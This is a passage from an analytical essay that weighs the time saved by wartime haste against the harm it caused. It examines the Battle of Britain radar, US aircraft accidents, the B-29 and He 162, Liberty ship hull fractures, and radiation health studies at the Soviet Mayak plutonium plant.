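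Historians also disagree about how close Britain came to losing. *Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain* (Fagan, Horwood and colleagues, 2020) summarises their positions. Derek Dempster and Derek Wood called the margin narrow, whereas Stephen Bungay holds that the Luftwaffe "never came close". Anthony Cumming argues that the Royal Navy was the real obstacle to an invasion. Sue Holwell and Peter Checkland give most credit to the RAF's whole information system, which included radar.

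The best argument for radar is the extra warning it gave. Chain Home had a range of roughly 100 miles, which gave half an hour's warning of bombers flying at 200 miles an hour. If coastal observers could see or hear the bombers 15 miles away, they would give less than five minutes' warning. A fighter needed about ten minutes to climb to 20,000 feet, plus the time its pilot took to reach it and take off. Without radar, the RAF would have had to keep fighters in the air all day. Keeping 12 of them over one stretch of coast for 14 hours, in one-hour patrols, would have taken 168 flights.

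Fagan and colleagues tried to measure how easily the battle could have gone the other way. One of them, MacKay, writes in *Killing Captain Hindsight* (2022) that history "takes place in an envelope of possibilities". Their paper explores those possibilities with a statistical method called weighted bootstrapping, which the University of York compares to a lotto machine. Each ball carries the events of one real day of the battle. The computer draws a ball, notes it, puts it back and draws again until it has a complete campaign, then repeats the process 10,000 times. To model a different German strategy, the researchers make some kinds of day more likely to be drawn.

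They score each campaign by the number of British fighter pilots:

pilots = starting number + 0.85 × 11 × days − pilots lost

Eleven new pilots arrived on an average day, and the researchers count each as 0.85 of an experienced pilot because novices died faster. They assume Germany would invade if Britain's pilot count stayed below a threshold for ten days before a date with suitable tides.

Nobody knows what that threshold was, so the researchers worked backwards from the chance a historian might give Britain of winning the real battle. A 50 percent chance implies a threshold of about 1,437 pilots, an 84 percent chance implies 1,383, and a 97.7 percent chance implies about 1,328. They then used these thresholds to calculate the odds for each alternative campaign.

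| German campaign | Chance of British victory if the real battle was an even bet | If it was 84% | If it was 97.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switch from airfields to London | 9.1% | 31.2% | 63.7% |
| More attacks on airfields, none on London | 1.1% | 9.0% | 33.6% |
| Start three weeks earlier | 0.3% | 3.8% | 18.0% |
| Start three weeks earlier, no switch to London | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

Much of the apparently enormous effect of an earlier start may come from how Fagan and colleagues set up the scenario. They kept the switch to bombing London on 7 September, so an earlier start lengthens the heavy fighting before that date from 30 days to 51. Their method also assumes that one day's fighting does not affect the next, and that the British would not have changed their tactics as their losses grew. The researchers themselves doubt that Germany could have started earlier, because the Luftwaffe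 had just lost 1,428 aircraft in France.

The study varies German timing and targets but not radar. Fighter Command had radar on every day in the record, so reshuffling those days cannot simulate a battle without it.

Chain Home was working ten months before the Battle of Britain began. If a better design had taken six months longer, it would still have been ready by July 1940, but the RAF would have had less time to practise with it and correct the faults exposed at Barking Creek. If it had taken a year longer, the RAF would have fought most of the battle without it. Nobody knows which delay is more realistic. Chain Home was probably a decisive benefit, since a few minutes' warning mattered so much and so few people died for it, but that verdict depends on a guess about how long the better design would have taken.

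### Flying accidents in the United States

The American records are much better for measuring harm. The Army Air Forces' 1945 statistical digest lists 52,651 accidents inside the continental United States from December 1941 to August 1945. They killed 14,903 people and wrecked 13,873 aircraft. The National Park Service's *World War II Plane Crashes in National Parks* cites a later count of 15,599 deaths, about 5 percent higher.

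These people died far from any enemy, while the air force was expanding rapidly. The service grew from 22,387 people in June 1939 to 2.37 million five years later, according to the Army Air Forces' *Personnel, Training and Crews*. Its aircraft flew about 96 million hours over the United States during the war, compared with less than a million hours in total in the year to June 1940. Even a careful air force would have lost many people in that much flying, so the rush to expand does not explain all of these deaths.

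| Period | Accidents per 100,000 hours | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | Deaths per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to June 1930 | 144 | 11 | 16 |
| Year to June 1940 | 51 | 5 | 10 |
| 1942 | 71 | 8 | 17 |
| 1943 | 64 | 7 | 17 |
| 1944 | 45 | 5 | 14 |
| January to August 1945 | 43 | 5 | 14 |

Flying had been getting safer for two decades before the war. The accident rate then rose by about 40 percent between 1940 and 1942, but by 1944 it had fallen below its pre-war level, even though the Army Air Forces were much larger. The death rate fell less, partly because more people were flying in bombers with large crews. A fatal accident killed an average of 2.0 people in the year to June 1940 and 2.5 during the war.

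A rough calculation can separate the two dangers. At the 1940 rate, 96 million flying hours would have led to about 4,700 fatal accidents. The actual number was 6,039. At 2.5 deaths each, the roughly 1,300 extra accidents killed about 3,300 people, a little over a fifth of all the deaths. That figure is a reasonable first estimate of H, the harm that haste added, in the formula for net value.

This comparison could be wrong in either direction. The 1940 figures include some flying overseas, and the mix of aircraft changed. Trainers made up 60 percent of the flying in the United States from 1943 onwards, and the simplest of them had few fatal accidents per hour, which would hide some of the added danger in other aircraft. But fighters crashed far more often than trainers or transports, regardless of haste. Over the whole war, the P-39 fighter had 245 accidents per 100,000 hours, compared with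 20 for the C-47 transport.

Comparing aircraft that did similar work partly avoids this problem. The army ordered two medium bombers, the B-25 and the B-26, in 1939 before either had flown, but the B-25 was developed from an earlier aircraft that had already flown. The B-26 had a small wing and landed fast, so new pilots found it hard to handle. In 1942 it had 162 accidents per 100,000 hours, compared with 104 for the B-25. The army then improved the training, and the manufacturer enlarged the wing. By 1945 the rates were 31 for the B-26 and 24 for the B-25. Most of the B-26's extra danger therefore seems to have come from giving a difficult aircraft to hurriedly trained pilots before either was ready.

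Student pilots also faced more risk. Time's *Army & Navy* reported that 13 in every 1,000 died in training before the war and 20 in every 1,000 after it began. A longer course might have prevented some of the additional deaths, but it would also have sent pilots to the front later. The army collected its accident figures to plan supplies, training and transfers, and its tables sort crashes by month and aircraft model. They cannot show whether a slower programme would have prevented those crashes or what harm the delay would have done.

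### The B-29 bomber

Boeing designed the B-29 to carry bombs much farther than earlier American bombers could. The army ordered 250 in 1941 and doubled the order in January 1942, although the first prototype did not fly until that September.

The B-29's engines were its main danger. Its four new 2,200-horsepower Wright R-3350s overheated because too little air reached the rear cylinders. Valves broke and fuel caught fire. Parts of each engine were made of magnesium, which is very hard to put out once it burns, so a fire could quickly spread to the wing.

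On 30 December 1942 an engine caught fire on the second prototype, and Boeing's chief test pilot, Eddie Allen, landed it. On 18 February 1943 he was flying it again when another fire broke out. The aircraft crashed into a meat-packing plant in Seattle, killing all eleven people on board, including Allen, as well as about 20 workers and a firefighter. Test flights largely stopped for more than three months.

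The factories kept producing bombers that mechanics then had to rebuild, which took up some of the time gained by early production. By the end of 1943 Boeing and its partners had completed nearly 100 B-29s, but only about 16 were fit to fly. In March and April 1944 the army sent mechanics to airfields in Kansas to get the first combat group ready. The bombers then flew to India by way of Karachi, where several crashed in April after their engines overheated in the hot weather. The army grounded the rest for about a week.

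The early combat losses were also mostly accidents or breakdowns. The Army Air Forces' tables list ten B-29s lost on combat missions in June 1944, the first month of operations, only one of them to enemy aircraft. By the end of the war the total had reached 414, with 267 (64 percent) lost to causes other than enemy aircraft or anti-aircraft fire. These causes included engine failures, but also bad weather and running out of fuel on very long flights over the sea, so haste caused only some of these losses.

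In 1944 the B-29 had about 14 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours flown over the United States, compared with about 10 for the B-24 and 4 for the B-17, both older four-engined bombers. The B-29's rate roughly halved in 1945. If it had matched the B-24's rate in both years, about 110 of the 415 people killed in B-29 accidents in the United States would have lived. If it had matched the B-17's, about 270 would have lived. Any new bomber has faults, so a slower programme would also have had some of these crashes, but it could have found the faults with fewer crews in the air.

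From June 1944, B-29s attacked Japan from bases in China that depended on fuel flown over the Himalayas. The official postwar United States Strategic Bombing Survey found these raids too light and inaccurate to have a significant effect. American forces captured better bases in the Mariana Islands that summer, and B-29s first bombed Tokyo from there on 24 November. If the B-29 had entered service five months later, the United States would have lost little more than the raids from China and the experience its crews gained on them.

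A delay of a year would have mattered far more. B-29s burned much of Tokyo on the night of 9 March 1945, killing around 100,000 people, and dropped the atomic bombs in August. Historians still dispute how much each of these attacks, and the Soviet declaration of war, contributed to Japan's surrender. The accident statistics leave out the people killed deliberately in B-29 raids, who far outnumber the airmen killed in accidents, and calling the aircraft's early arrival a benefit requires taking a view on those deaths. From the American government's point of view, it was probably a benefit with avoidable harm. The B-29 had to be reliable by the winter of 1944, and rushing it to India that spring gained little.

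### Germany's He 162 jet fighter

In September 1944 the German air ministry asked manufacturers for a cheap jet fighter that they could build quickly, largely of wood. Heinkel's He 162 first flew on 6 December. On that flight, part of the undercarriage door came off because the glue failed. British bombing had destroyed the factory that made the proper adhesive, and the substitute was acidic and damaged the wood. Heinkel nevertheless showed the aircraft to officials four days later. Part of the wing broke away at high speed, and the test pilot, Gotthold Peter, died in the crash.

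Work barely paused. A second prototype flew before the end of the month, and factories kept building the fighter. Concentration-camp prisoners made fuselages in an underground factory near Vienna, so the harm extended well beyond the pilots.

The Luftwaffe received roughly 120 He 162s, and its one operational unit began fighting with them in April 1945. By the usual count, the unit lost 13 aircraft and ten pilots in about three weeks, but only two of the aircraft were shot down. Engine or structural failures caused most of the other losses. The pilots may have destroyed a few Allied aircraft, but they did not affect the course of the war.

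Heinkel saved a great deal of time, since a new fighter normally took years. Even so, the He 162 was a pure loss for Germany, and this was foreseeable. Galland opposed the project in 1944. He wanted the resources to go to the Me 262, a jet already in service, when Germany was running out of fuel and trained pilots. Germany surrendered eight months after the ministry asked for the He 162. A more careful programme would have missed the war, and Germany would have lost nothing as a result.

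## Fracture statistics of the Liberty ships

Liberty ships were slow, plain cargo steamers. American shipyards built thousands of them from 1941, when German submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than the Allies could replace them. To save time, the yards welded the hulls instead of riveting them. Many hulls then cracked, and a few broke in two. Investigators counted the cracks and knew how many ships had been built, so this case has a measured failure rate to compare with the time saved.

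### Why the yards chose welding

*Workhorse of the Fleet* (Bourneuf, 1990) reports that submarines, mines, aircraft and surface raiders sank more than 215 merchant ships in the first four months of the war. British yards could not keep up, so in September 1940 a British mission sailed to New York to order 60 simple cargo steamers. The United States soon adapted the British design for its own emergency fleet.

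The Senate's Special Committee Investigating the National Defense Program, under Harry Truman, explained the choice of the Liberty ship design in *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944). The basic design was at least 25 years old, but the plans were ready, and the ship had a piston steam engine, so it did not take turbines and diesels that the navy needed. It could make only 11 knots, a sacrifice of performance like the one Britain made with its first radar stations.

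Welding was riskier than riveting because few shipbuilders had experience of it. Riveters pin overlapping plates together, while welders melt the plates' edges into one another. Welding saved the weight of the overlaps, let the new yards do without the compressed-air equipment that riveters use, and made prefabrication easier. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, explains that a yard's output depended on how many slipways it had and how long each ship occupied one. Workers therefore welded large sections elsewhere in the yard, where they could turn the steel to a convenient angle, before cranes lifted the sections onto the slipway. Each ship contained almost 600,000 feet of welded joints, or more than 110 miles.

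The first Liberty ship, the Patrick Henry, took 244 days from the laying of the keel to delivery. The average building time fell to about 105 days by July 1942, a little over 50 by June 1943 and about 42 by the middle of 1944. In the First World War, experienced yards had needed 10 to 12 months for a similar ship at most two-thirds as large. One yard finished the Robert E. Peary in about a week, but Thompson calls this a publicity stunt, and the yard's next fastest ship took 25 days.

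Welding explains only part of the fall in building time. The first ships were unusually slow to build because work on them began while the yards were still under construction.

### How a ship could break in harbour

The tanker Schenectady had just completed its sea trials when it broke at a dock in Portland, Oregon, on the night of 16 January 1943. It was a T2 tanker, not a Liberty ship, but yards in the same emergency programme welded both types. TWI's *Schenectady T2 tanker* describes a still night, with air at about −3°C and water at 4°C. The deck and sides split with a noise heard a mile away, and the ship folded upwards in the middle, held together only by its bottom plates.

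Ballast in the bow and stern was bending the ship and stretching its deck. Investigators calculated a stress of 68 newtons per square millimetre, less than a third of what ordinary ship steel can take before it stretches permanently. The crack began at a bad weld, in a place where the design already concentrated the stress.

Warm steel usually bends and stretches before it breaks, which absorbs a lot of energy. Below a certain temperature, the same steel can snap like glass, especially if it contains a notch. A notch is any abrupt change in the metal's shape, such as a flaw in a weld or the square corner of a cargo hatch. The force that the missing metal would have carried has to pass around the notch, so the stress is highest at its tip.

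Engineers later expressed the danger as a stress intensity, K. For a simple crack through a wide plate,

K = σ√(πa)

where σ is the stress in the plate and a is half the crack's length. The crack runs when K exceeds the toughness of the steel, which falls in the cold. A crack four times as long has twice the stress intensity, so if the stress stays the same, a crack becomes harder to stop as it grows. In a riveted ship it would usually stop at the edge of the plate. A welded hull is in effect a single sheet of steel, and a crack can run right around it.

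Investigators took a long time to identify the cause because the broken plates passed all the standard tests. Kobayashi explains in *Brittle fracture of Liberty Ships* that a small sample pulled apart at room temperature stretches before it breaks, even if a large cold structure made from the same steel would not. Many people blamed careless welders or stresses locked into the hull as the welds cooled, but the cracks often ran away from the welds and through sound plate.

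Sinclair's *US built merchant ship structural failures* (2008), a summary of a chapter in Peter Elphick's book *Liberty*, credits metallurgists, particularly a Cambridge team led by Constance Tipper, with finding the cause of the fractures. They traced the failures to steel that became brittle at a notch in the cold. American steel contained less manganese in proportion to carbon than British steel and was more prone to this, which explained why welded ships built in Britain had fewer failures. A few batches of American steel were so prone to it that they could crack in tropical waters.

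### What the figures count

In April 1943 the Secretary of the Navy appointed a board to investigate welded merchant ships. Its *Final report of a Board of investigation* (U.S. Navy Department, 1947), completed in July 1946, covered 4,694 ships of all types, of which 970, about one in five, had suffered fractures. *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser’s WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016), a post on the history blog of Kaiser Permanente, a health organisation that Kaiser founded, gives the board's figures for the worst cases. Twenty-five ships fractured completely across the bottom or the strength deck, the deck that carries most of the load when the hull bends. Eight ships were lost, and 26 people died.

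The board blamed the fractures on notches combined with steel that was sensitive to them at the temperatures in which the ships sailed. It concluded that locked-in stresses made no material contribution, but Kobayashi considers them the main cause in a few cases, including the Schenectady.

Other figures in circulation are much higher or lower, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Ships covered |
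|---|---|---|
| 970 | Ships with at least one fracture | 4,694 welded merchant ships of all types, to 1946 |
| 1,441 | Separate incidents on those 970 ships | The same |
| 1,031 | Separate incidents | Liberty ships only, to 1946 |
| 346 | Ships with at least one fracture | 1,655 Liberty ships, to spring 1944 |
| 132 | Incidents that sank a ship or made it clearly unsafe | All types, to March 1946 |
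| 62 | Ships with serious structural failures | 1,917 Liberty ships delivered by February 1944 |
| 25 | Complete fractures of the deck or bottom | All types, to 1946 |

Time reported in 1944 that 62 Liberty ships had fractured, about 3 percent of those then in service. The Truman committee counted 346, or 21 percent of a slightly smaller group. Its count is higher because it includes ships with small cracks in unimportant parts of the hull.

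Some of the larger claims are wrong. Kobayashi's overview states that more than 200 Liberty ships sank or were damaged beyond repair, which is impossible if only eight welded ships of any kind were lost to fractures. The claim probably comes from Parker's figure, cited later in the overview, of 233 ships that sank or suffered serious damage. Most seriously damaged ships, including the Schenectady, went back to sea. Wright (2005), in *Fracture*, states that some 30 percent of the early Liberty ships suffered "catastrophic fracture", which is plausible only if the figure includes cracks of every size.

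The board's count of 26 deaths stops in 1946, but the surviving ships stayed in service for years. In February 1952 the tanker Pendleton broke in two off Cape Cod, and nine of its crew died. The count also excludes workers hurt in the shipyards. Even so, fractures killed few people compared with enemy action, which killed thousands of American merchant seamen.

### Did faster work produce worse ships?

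Economists long used the Liberty yards as a textbook example of learning by doing, in which people become more productive by repeating a task. In 1965 Leonard Rapping estimated that each doubling of a yard's total past output raised its current output by 11 to 34 percent, given the same labour and number of slipways. He assumed that the yards' equipment hardly changed and that every ship was equally good.

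Thompson checked both assumptions against records in the National Archives. At Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles, the labour needed per ship fell from 1.7 million hours for the first to 475,000 for the last. But the yard had also kept adding cranes, welding machines and prefabrication buildings. The government eventually invested three times the amount approved for the yard's original 14 slipways.

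Thompson found that ships built when a yard was more productive were more likely to develop fractures. He blamed defective welding, encouraged by poor supervision and bonuses for fast work. In his 1997 working paper, he concluded that learning explained almost none of Calship's improvement after accounting for other factors. The published version, Thompson (2001), is more cautious. It finds that estimates of learning are sensitive to the equipment figures used, and that the yards achieved part of their productivity gain by sacrificing quality.

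This is good evidence that some of the hurry made ships more dangerous, but a comparison between yards complicates that conclusion. The table combines Thompson's building times with the Truman committee's count of fractured ships.

| Yard | Days to build its last Liberty ship | Liberty ships with fractures, to spring 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 25 | 33% |
| Richmond No. 2, California | 27 | 8% |
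| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 40 | 10% |
| Calship, Los Angeles | 48 | 43% |

Richmond No. 2 built ships almost as fast as Oregon and had about a quarter of its fracture rate. Calship was the slowest of the four yards and had the highest rate. Bethlehem-Fairfield used some rivets, which may have helped, but Richmond No. 2 did as well without them.

The comparison between yards is not entirely fair because, as the Truman committee warned, some yards sent more of their ships into cold seas. How crews sailed the ships mattered too. Convoys kept their speed in heavy weather, and ships often came home nearly empty, which put more strain on the hull. Sinclair notes that the same types of ship had fewer failures in British and Norwegian service than under American officers, who had less experience at sea. Still, such large differences between fast yards suggest that a yard could build sound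 ships quickly.

### Ships built and ships sunk

The United States had 1,375 merchant ships when it entered the war. By July 1942 it had slightly under 1,300, because the enemy had sunk more than the yards had delivered. The shortage of shipping limited the whole war effort, since troops and weapons were useless until ships carried them overseas. Britain had already had a period when it used more supplies each month than it received, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade*.

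American officials measured ship construction in deadweight tons, the weight a ship can carry, while losses are usually given in gross tons, which measure a ship's enclosed volume. A Liberty ship was about 10,800 deadweight tons but about 7,200 gross tons, so comparing the figures directly would overstate construction by half. The table converts the Truman committee's figures to gross tons at that ratio and compares them with the totals in the British official history of the war at sea.

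| Monthly average, gross tons | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| American merchant ships delivered | about 450,000 | about 1,070,000 |
| Allied and neutral ships lost | about 650,000 | about 270,000 |

British and Canadian yards built enough additional ships in 1942 to bring the Allies close to replacing that year's losses. Construction overtook sinkings in the second half of 1942 or early in 1943, depending on which fleets and losses one includes, and then far exceeded them.

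Between 1942 and 1943, annual American deliveries rose by about 7.4 million gross tons and annual losses fell by about 4.6 million. On this crude measure, shipbuilding accounts for roughly three-fifths of the improvement. But saving a ship was worth more than building one, because its crew and cargo survived too.

Most of the fall in losses came from better-protected convoys, long-range aircraft and codebreaking. In May 1943 the Allies destroyed about 40 submarines, and Germany withdrew most of the others from the North Atlantic convoy routes. Harry Hinsley, the official historian of British wartime intelligence, gave a large share of the credit to codebreaking, which let convoys steer around waiting submarines. Clay Blair argued that the submarines never came close to cutting Britain off, since nearly all the ships in Atlantic convoys arrived. If Blair was right, the new ships mattered less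 for saving Britain from defeat than for letting the Allies attack sooner.

The alternative to welding was the same fleet with riveted hulls, arriving later. Nobody knows how much later, but the break-even delay can be estimated. American yards delivered 1,896 merchant ships in 1943, about five a day, so the eight ships lost to fractures equal about a day and a half of production. If each of the 970 fractured ships spent a month under repair, the lost service averages about six days per ship across all 4,694 ships. Adding three years of lost service for each of the eight lost ships brings the average to about eight days, so riveting would have come out ahead only if it delayed ships by less than that.

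Welding gave the Allies more shipping, even allowing for the fractures, if it put the average ship into service more than eight days sooner. It almost certainly did. The Truman committee, which had no reason to favour the shipyards, thought the programme's output would have been impossible without welding. Admiral Land, the head of the Maritime Commission, told the committee that welded ships were more likely than riveted ones to reach port after a torpedo hit, though he was defending his own programme.

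### Which fractures were avoidable

The brittle steel was the hardest problem to avoid. *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan* (Williams and Meyerson, 1949) examined a tanker from the wartime programme that broke in two in December 1948, on a day when the air temperature fell from about 20°C to 1°C in 12 hours. The steel met the standards of its time. According to a covering letter to the report, buyers had not recognised sensitivity to notches as important when they ordered it. Metallurgists had been able to measure that sensitivity since early in the century, by swinging a hammer at a notched bar, but no rule required shipbuilders to test for it. Developing a better steel in 1941 would have taken time, and ordinary steel was already scarce.

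The square hatch corners were much easier to avoid, since rounding them from the start would have taken almost no time. The old British design had them because they were acceptable in a riveted hull, and nobody changed them for a welded one. Several large riveted liners had cracked between the wars, some at the windows in their upper decks. In February 1942 a welder watched cracks spread through the Ocean Justice, one of the ships that American yards were building for Britain to nearly the same design. Despite these warnings, the order to round the hatch corners came only on 12 August 1943, seven months after the Schenectady broke.

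In February 1944 the Maritime Commission also began cutting slots in the deck and riveting a steel strap over each one. The slot stops a crack just as the edge of a riveted plate does, and the strap restores the deck's strength. This was easy on a new ship but expensive on a finished one. About 1,000 existing Liberty ships were modified this way.

The design changes seem to have worked. The Truman committee counted 103 incidents of the most serious class on Liberty ships by May 1944. Sinclair gives 132 for all types of ship by March 1946. If both used the same definition, fewer than 30 happened in the 22 months between the two counts, even though that period included two winters and the fleet was larger. Better welding and the end of convoys probably helped too.

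Two yards built some Liberty ships as tankers, with extra internal walls that stiffened the hull, and these fractured less often than the other ships from the same yards. At Calship, 7 of the 30 tankers had fractures (23 percent), compared with 68 of the other 143 ships (48 percent). At the Delta yard in New Orleans, 4 of 32 tankers (13 percent) had fractures, compared with 21 of 54 other ships (39 percent). This suggests that a stronger structure helped, though the tankers may have been newer and so had less time to crack. The extra walls took more steel and labour than a rounded corner.

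Careless welding brought little lasting gain in speed. The navy board reported in 1944 that early in the war the yards had generally ignored planned welding procedures when these seemed to slow production, but that their practice improved after January 1943. Average building times halved between July 1942 and June 1943 and kept falling. The Truman committee concluded that the yards saved time in the long run by attending to details they had once neglected. The stresses that welding left in the steel mattered less than the committee believed, but defective welds did start cracks, including the one that split the Schenectady.

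Welding the ships was therefore beneficial, though it caused some avoidable harm. The Allies had to accept some fractures to use a new method with the steel available, but the square corners and much of the bad welding saved them little or no time.

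## Health studies of the Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak

Much of the harm at Mayak appeared as cancer, sometimes decades after exposure, whereas the Liberty ships' steel cracked within months. Researchers have followed tens of thousands of workers and villagers to count the cases, which gives an unusually direct estimate of H, the harm done. The dates of the exposures matter as much as their size, because only risks taken before the first Soviet nuclear test, on 29 August 1949, could have brought that test forward.

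### How the plant made plutonium

In August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Stalin told his officials to provide atomic weapons "in the shortest possible time". Cochran and Norris quote this order in their history of Soviet warhead production, compiled for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. They report that some 70,000 prisoners from 12 labour camps built the Mayak complex. Its first reactor took 18 months to build and started up in June 1948.

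The reactor was a block of graphite with 1,168 vertical channels holding slugs of uranium cased in aluminium. When uranium atoms split, they release neutrons. Other uranium atoms absorb some of these and turn into plutonium within days. At a second plant, which opened in December 1948, workers dissolved the slugs in acid and separated the plutonium from the remaining uranium and the fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms. A third plant turned the plutonium into metal. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) dates the first plutonium concentrate to February 1949 and the first weapons-grade metal to that August, the month of the test.

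The clearest case of accepting danger for speed came in early 1949. The aluminium tubes in the reactor had corroded and were leaking, so managers shut it down in January to replace them. Crews could have dropped the uranium slugs out through the bottom, which was safer but would have damaged them, and the country had no other uranium available. Workers instead lifted tens of thousands of radioactive slugs out through the top to reuse them, and the reactor restarted in late March.

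In 1949 workers at Mayak's reactor absorbed an average of about 940 milligrays (mGy) of radiation, three times the official limit of roughly 300. At the separation plant the average peaked at about 1,130 mGy in 1951. Most people receive less than 1 mGy a year of external radiation from rocks and cosmic rays. A few workers received more than 4,000 mGy in a year, a dose that could kill about half the people who received it all at once. In 1949, according to the radiation researcher Tamara Azizova, doctors first diagnosed a Mayak worker with chronic radiation sickness, which affects the blood and nerves.

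The historian Kate Brown writes that the plant cut corners on training, buildings, safety and radiation monitoring as it rushed to end the American nuclear monopoly. Security officials made workers memorise complicated blueprints and kept them ignorant of the harm the materials could do. She also blames a tight budget, so haste was not the only cause. Managers knew they were breaking their own dose limit, which counts against them even if they are judged only on what they knew at the time.

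### The river, the lake and the tanks

The separation plant produced far more liquid waste than plutonium. Staff put the most concentrated waste in tanks and sent the rest into the Techa, a small river that was the main source of drinking water for the villages along it. Kossenko, Akleyev and colleagues (1994), in *Analysis of Chronic Radiation Sickness Cases*, estimated that about 2.7 million curies went into the river between 1949 and 1956. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays a second.) About 124,000 people lived along the Techa and the river it joins, and about 28,000 of them received doses that could have affected their health.

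Metlino, a village of 1,200 people, was 7 km downstream. Its residents received an average of 500 to 1,000 mGy in 1951 from external radiation alone. Officials surveyed the river that summer but did not ban the use of its water until 1953. They gave no reason for the ban, so some villagers kept using the water until guards began enforcing the ban in 1956. The evacuation of Metlino also took until 1956. Doctors diagnosed 940 villagers with chronic radiation sickness, though Kossenko and colleagues question how certain many of those diagnoses were.

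In September 1951 the plant began diverting waste to Lake Karachay, which had no surface outlet. *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993) reports that the lake had accumulated 120 million curies of long-lived material by 1990, and that some had seeped into groundwater. In 1967, after a dry winter and a hot summer, wind blew dust carrying about 600 curies from the lake's shores over an area where 41,500 people lived.

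A larger store for concentrated waste opened in 1953, with steel tanks that needed constant cooling. Some instruments failed, and the radiation was too strong for anyone to repair them. One tank's cooling then stopped without anyone noticing. The waste contained sodium acetate, which can burn, and sodium nitrate, which supplies oxygen. The waste dried out, heated to about 350°C and exploded on 29 September 1957 with the force of 70 to 100 tons of TNT. About 90 percent of the 20 million curies of radioactivity that escaped fell close to the tank. The rest drifted across the countryside, and the authorities moved about 10,200 people.

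### What researchers found along the river

A cohort study follows everyone in a defined group, such as all the people who lived in certain villages in certain years, whether or not they fall ill. Researchers then compare members who received higher doses with members of the same age and sex who received lower ones. This avoids the error of starting with sick people and looking for radiation in their past.

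The main result is the excess relative risk, which is the proportion by which a given dose raises the normal rate of a disease. Suppose 100 people in a group would normally die of cancer. If 106 die in an otherwise identical group whose members each received 100 mGy, the excess relative risk is 0.06 per 100 mGy.

The same figure is also the latest estimate for solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and lymph) among people exposed to the river or the 1957 explosion. Preston (2024), in *Mortality and Cancer Incidence in the Techa River and 1957 Accident Cohorts*, reports 3,783 deaths from solid cancer among 47,950 people with an average dose of 37 mGy. The estimate's 95 percent confidence interval, which allows for chance, runs from 0.018 to 0.107. Preston finds the risk roughly comparable to that of the Japanese atomic bomb survivors, who received their doses almost at once,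 so spreading the dose over years seems to have given the villagers little protection.

Applying this estimate to the average dose in each part of the cohort suggests that radiation caused about 90 of the 3,783 deaths, with a range of roughly 30 to 160. Nobody can identify which deaths radiation caused, because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other.

The effect on leukaemia was proportionally much larger, because strontium from the river water settles in bone and irradiates the marrow. Krestinina (2024), in *Stochastic Effects of Environmental Radiation Exposure*, gives an excess relative risk of 0.22 per 100 mGy of marrow dose, with an interval from 0.088 to 0.45. The average marrow dose was 278 mGy, and there were 86 leukaemia deaths, excluding one type that radiation is not thought to cause. By the same arithmetic as before, about 33 of these deaths are attributable to radiation.

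These estimates probably miss some deaths. About a third of the 47,950 people in the cohort had moved away or dropped out of the records. The cohort also leaves out villagers born along the river after 1949, whom researchers have since added to a larger group of about 63,000. The United States stopped paying for the joint research after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl (2025) note in *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* that many results have yet to be published.

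### What researchers found among the workers

The worker cohort includes 25,757 people who started at the plant between 1948 and 1982. In *Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers* (2015), Sokolnikov, Preston and colleagues counted 1,825 deaths from solid cancers outside the lung, liver and bone, the organs where plutonium collects. The excess relative risk from external radiation was 0.16 per gray (1,000 mGy), or 0.016 per 100 mGy. This is about a quarter of the estimate for the villagers, though the two studies cover different cancers and people of different ages.

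Workers in a more recent follow-up, *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* (2026), had received an average of 430 mGy of gamma radiation. At that dose, radiation would account for a little over 100 of the 1,825 deaths.

Inhaled plutonium added lung cancers to that number. *30 Years of International Collaboration on Cancer Risk Estimation* (Sokolnikov and Preston, 2024) cites a 2021 analysis of 930 lung cancer deaths that put the excess relative risk at 3.5 per gray of plutonium dose for men and 8.9 for women. A lung dose of 100 mGy would raise a man's risk by 35 percent and a woman's by 89 percent. Few women at the plant smoked, so their risk was low to begin with, and the larger percentage doesn't necessarily mean that more of them died. The excess relative risk per gray falls with age for both sexes.

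### What dose reconstruction can recover

Much of the evidence about the villagers' doses comes from their teeth. The body treats strontium like calcium and builds it into growing teeth and bones, and tooth enamel keeps almost all of it for life. Villagers who were small children during the worst releases therefore have the most strontium in their enamel. Researchers can work out how much strontium villagers consumed each year by comparing the enamel of people born in different years.

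*Retrospective dosimetry of the emergency exposed population of the Urals region* (Shishkina, Tolstykh and colleagues, 2024) describes measurements of about 12,000 people's teeth and whole-body measurements of 21,200 people. The researchers also know how far each of 14,300 households lived from the river, and they have tested bricks from buildings near Metlino. When heated, the bricks give off light in proportion to the radiation they have absorbed.

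Researchers cannot use strontium to work out everything that was in the water, because some radioactive materials decayed before anyone measured them. *Review of historical monitoring data on Techa River contamination* dates the first reliable series of river measurements to July 1951, when the worst period was nearly over. For 1950 and 1951, researchers have only isolated readings of radiation on the banks and must fill the gaps with a model. They must also assume how long people of each age spent near the water.

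Critics have argued that the releases contained far more short-lived material than the dose estimates allow for. In response, Degteva, Shagina and colleagues (2012) recalculated the releases at about 3.1 million curies in *Reevaluation of Waterborne Releases of Radioactive Materials from the Mayak Production Association*. They point out that the doses depend more on strontium measured in people than on the plant's release records.

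The worker records have different gaps. The plant issued film badges from the start, but a foreword to the report by Kossenko and colleagues mentions scientists who left theirs at home when they expected a high reading. Supervisors sometimes wrote down a dose at or just below the limit instead of the real one. Plutonium monitoring began only in the 1960s, and *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* reports that about 8,000 of the 17,000 workers who might have inhaled plutonium have usable urine measurements. Researchers must estimate how much a worker inhaled in 1949 from what the body was still excreting many years later. As methods changed, the estimated lung cancer risk per gray for men went from 4.7 to 7, then 7.4, then 3.5.

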